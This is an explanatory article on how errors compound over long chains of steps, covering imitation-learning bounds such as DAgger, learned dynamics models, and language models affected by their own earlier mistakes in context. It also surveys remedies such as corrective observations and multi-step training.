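A sequence of actions can take a program outside its training data in the same way. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to copy an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. If such a program chooses the wrong action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$.

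The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and may lead to further errors at all the remaining steps. A car that makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step and can never get back on the road spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 19 in a 200-step drive. If it always returned after one step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$, if two conditions hold. The program must have error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it gets itself into, and a wrong action must add at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the expert hands over control one step at a time. Each extra step under the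 program's control adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only if the program makes a mistake at that step, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

Their training method, DAgger, is designed to meet the condition on $\varepsilon$. The program drives, the expert labels each situation the program reaches with the right action, and the researchers add these labels to the training data and retrain. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations that the program's mistakes lead to. The method requires an expert who is available throughout training and a model that can copy the expert in all these situations.

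Later work showed that recordings alone can sometimes be enough. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves linear growth for programs trained to give the expert's actions a high probability, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program uses one rule for all steps. Longer recordings then provide more examples of that rule, so $\varepsilon$ falls as $T$ rises. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds for a fixed $\varepsilon$.

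Such guarantees assume that the program can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when it chooses between a few buttons but not when it sets a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with $T$, even if both the system and the expert damp disturbances. In their proof, the recordings fit two different systems, and copying the expert closely enough destabilizes one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all eventually led to smaller errors than using any of the learned programs.

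The proof applies to programs whose actions vary smoothly with the state, apart from random noise that does not depend on the state. In the same simulation, programs made smaller errors if they predicted several actions at once and carried them all out before reading the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary copying works if the demonstrations are varied enough.

### Measurements on simulated systems and robots

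*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) measured how errors grow when neural networks predict a system's motion step by step. The simplest systems had three variables and a number $\rho$ that determines whether disturbances eventually die out ($\rho$ below 1) or grow ($\rho$ above 1). When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error soon levelled off. It was much larger when $\rho$ was close to 1, and for $\rho$ above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

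The recursion would have overestimated the error in the stable systems over long chains, because it assumes the worst single-step amplification at every step. With $\rho = 0.5$, a single step can multiply the largest error among the three variables by up to 2.5, and with $L = 2.5$ the bound grows exponentially, but the disturbances die out over many steps.

An error can level off at a high value. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions were already useless for controlling the system by the time the error leveled off. They also found that more noise made the predictions worse but didn't make the errors diverge faster.

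They conclude that the system's dynamics usually matter more than the choice of model. On the simple systems, a linear model and even one that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. This comparison is weak evidence because the control commands had a random effect in every run, which no model could have learned. On the simulated robots, the ranking of the models changed from task to task.

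*SkyJEPA* (2026) compares two networks that predict the flight of a four-rotor drone. One predicts the drone's state directly, and the other predicts a learned representation of it. Around step 30, the direct network's error grew by about 0.14 per step, compared with 0.06 for the other.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier answers usually stay in its context, the text it takes as input for the next answer. If every step of a task is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, all $T$ steps are right with probability $p^T$. For $p = 0.99$ this probability falls to one half after 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ after 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

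One experiment tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it was then given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of the runs.

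Accuracy also declined from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so an earlier error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Larger models lost less accuracy on long texts, but wrong answers in the history still reduced it.

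The exception was Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers, which may explain the stable accuracy.

Thinking does not protect models from errors in their input in every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

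| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 |

The two strongest models, both from 2025, lost much less than most of the others, and lost nothing on some of the other competitions. Telling the open models explicitly that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. A wrong solution to the same problem is probably harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn.

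Other studies of newer models record mistakes without inserting any, so they can't separate the effect of a mistake from the difficulty of the task. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test using medical conversations, GPT-5 was wrong on 38.6% of turns after a wrong answer and 6.3% of turns after a correct one. Some of this gap would appear even if mistakes had no effect on later answers. If a tenth of conversations were hard, with 40% of answers wrong, and the rest were easy, with 5% wrong, the error rate would be 21% after a wrong answer and 7% after a correct one, because a wrong answer is more likely to come from a hard conversation than a correct one is.

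The formula $p^T$ can also underestimate success rates. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of short tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 35% for chains of 20 tasks. The model passed 72.7% of these chains. Part of the difference is an artifact, because the graders did not check every intermediate result of a chain.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used a stricter test. The model gpt-oss-120b had to compute a checksum through 196 calls to simple tools, copying four large numbers from call to call. An accuracy of 99% per step would give a success rate of 14%. On one company's servers, the model was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer. On another's, only two runs produced an answer, and both were wrong. A further 71 runs with each company, some of them aborted development runs, produced no answer. The success rate fell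 sharply when the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Sinha and colleagues had found that deleting older turns helped, but their task required only the latest total. Deleting the history removes old mistakes but can also remove information the model needs.

### Keeping a chain stable

A chain can stay accurate in a system that amplifies errors if new observations correct it often enough. Suppose $L = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and an observation removes a fifth of the error after every step. The old error then shrinks to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times its size at each step, and the total levels off below 0.07. Without observations, the bound is 11.6 after 50 steps.

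Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows the same effect in a language model. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, numbered a series of records without a mistake in 8,000 steps. Around step 100 of new runs, Serval changed the number in the model's last answer to one that was 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, and the error stayed at 10, as in a chain with $L = 1$. When a reminder of the correct number preceded every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

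New information helps only if the system uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs in which teams of language models worked on long tasks. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no model acted on it. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't measure how often such evidence leads to a correction. Asking a model to correct its own work without outside feedback is a weaker remedy. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), it does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

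Another remedy is to train a model on predictions that span several steps. In ordinary training, every prediction starts from a true state. Modellers can instead run the model forward from its own predictions during training and penalize its distance from the recorded path, as in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026). Like DAgger, this trains the model on states that its own errors lead to, but it uses the recorded path instead of an expert.

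*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) reports that such training made networks less accurate over one step but more accurate over the number of steps used in training. The loss of one-step accuracy can be worthwhile when predicting many steps ahead. For example, if the training raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.02 but lowers the model's $L$ from 1.1 to 1, the bound is higher after 5 steps (0.10 instead of 0.06) but lower beyond about 14 steps. After 50 steps, it is 1.0 instead of 11.6.

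In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even the true rule amplifies small differences, so training cannot remove the growth of errors. A model that damped those differences would misrepresent the system. If small errors double every ten steps, making both the starting state and the model ten times as accurate extends a useful forecast by only about 33 steps.
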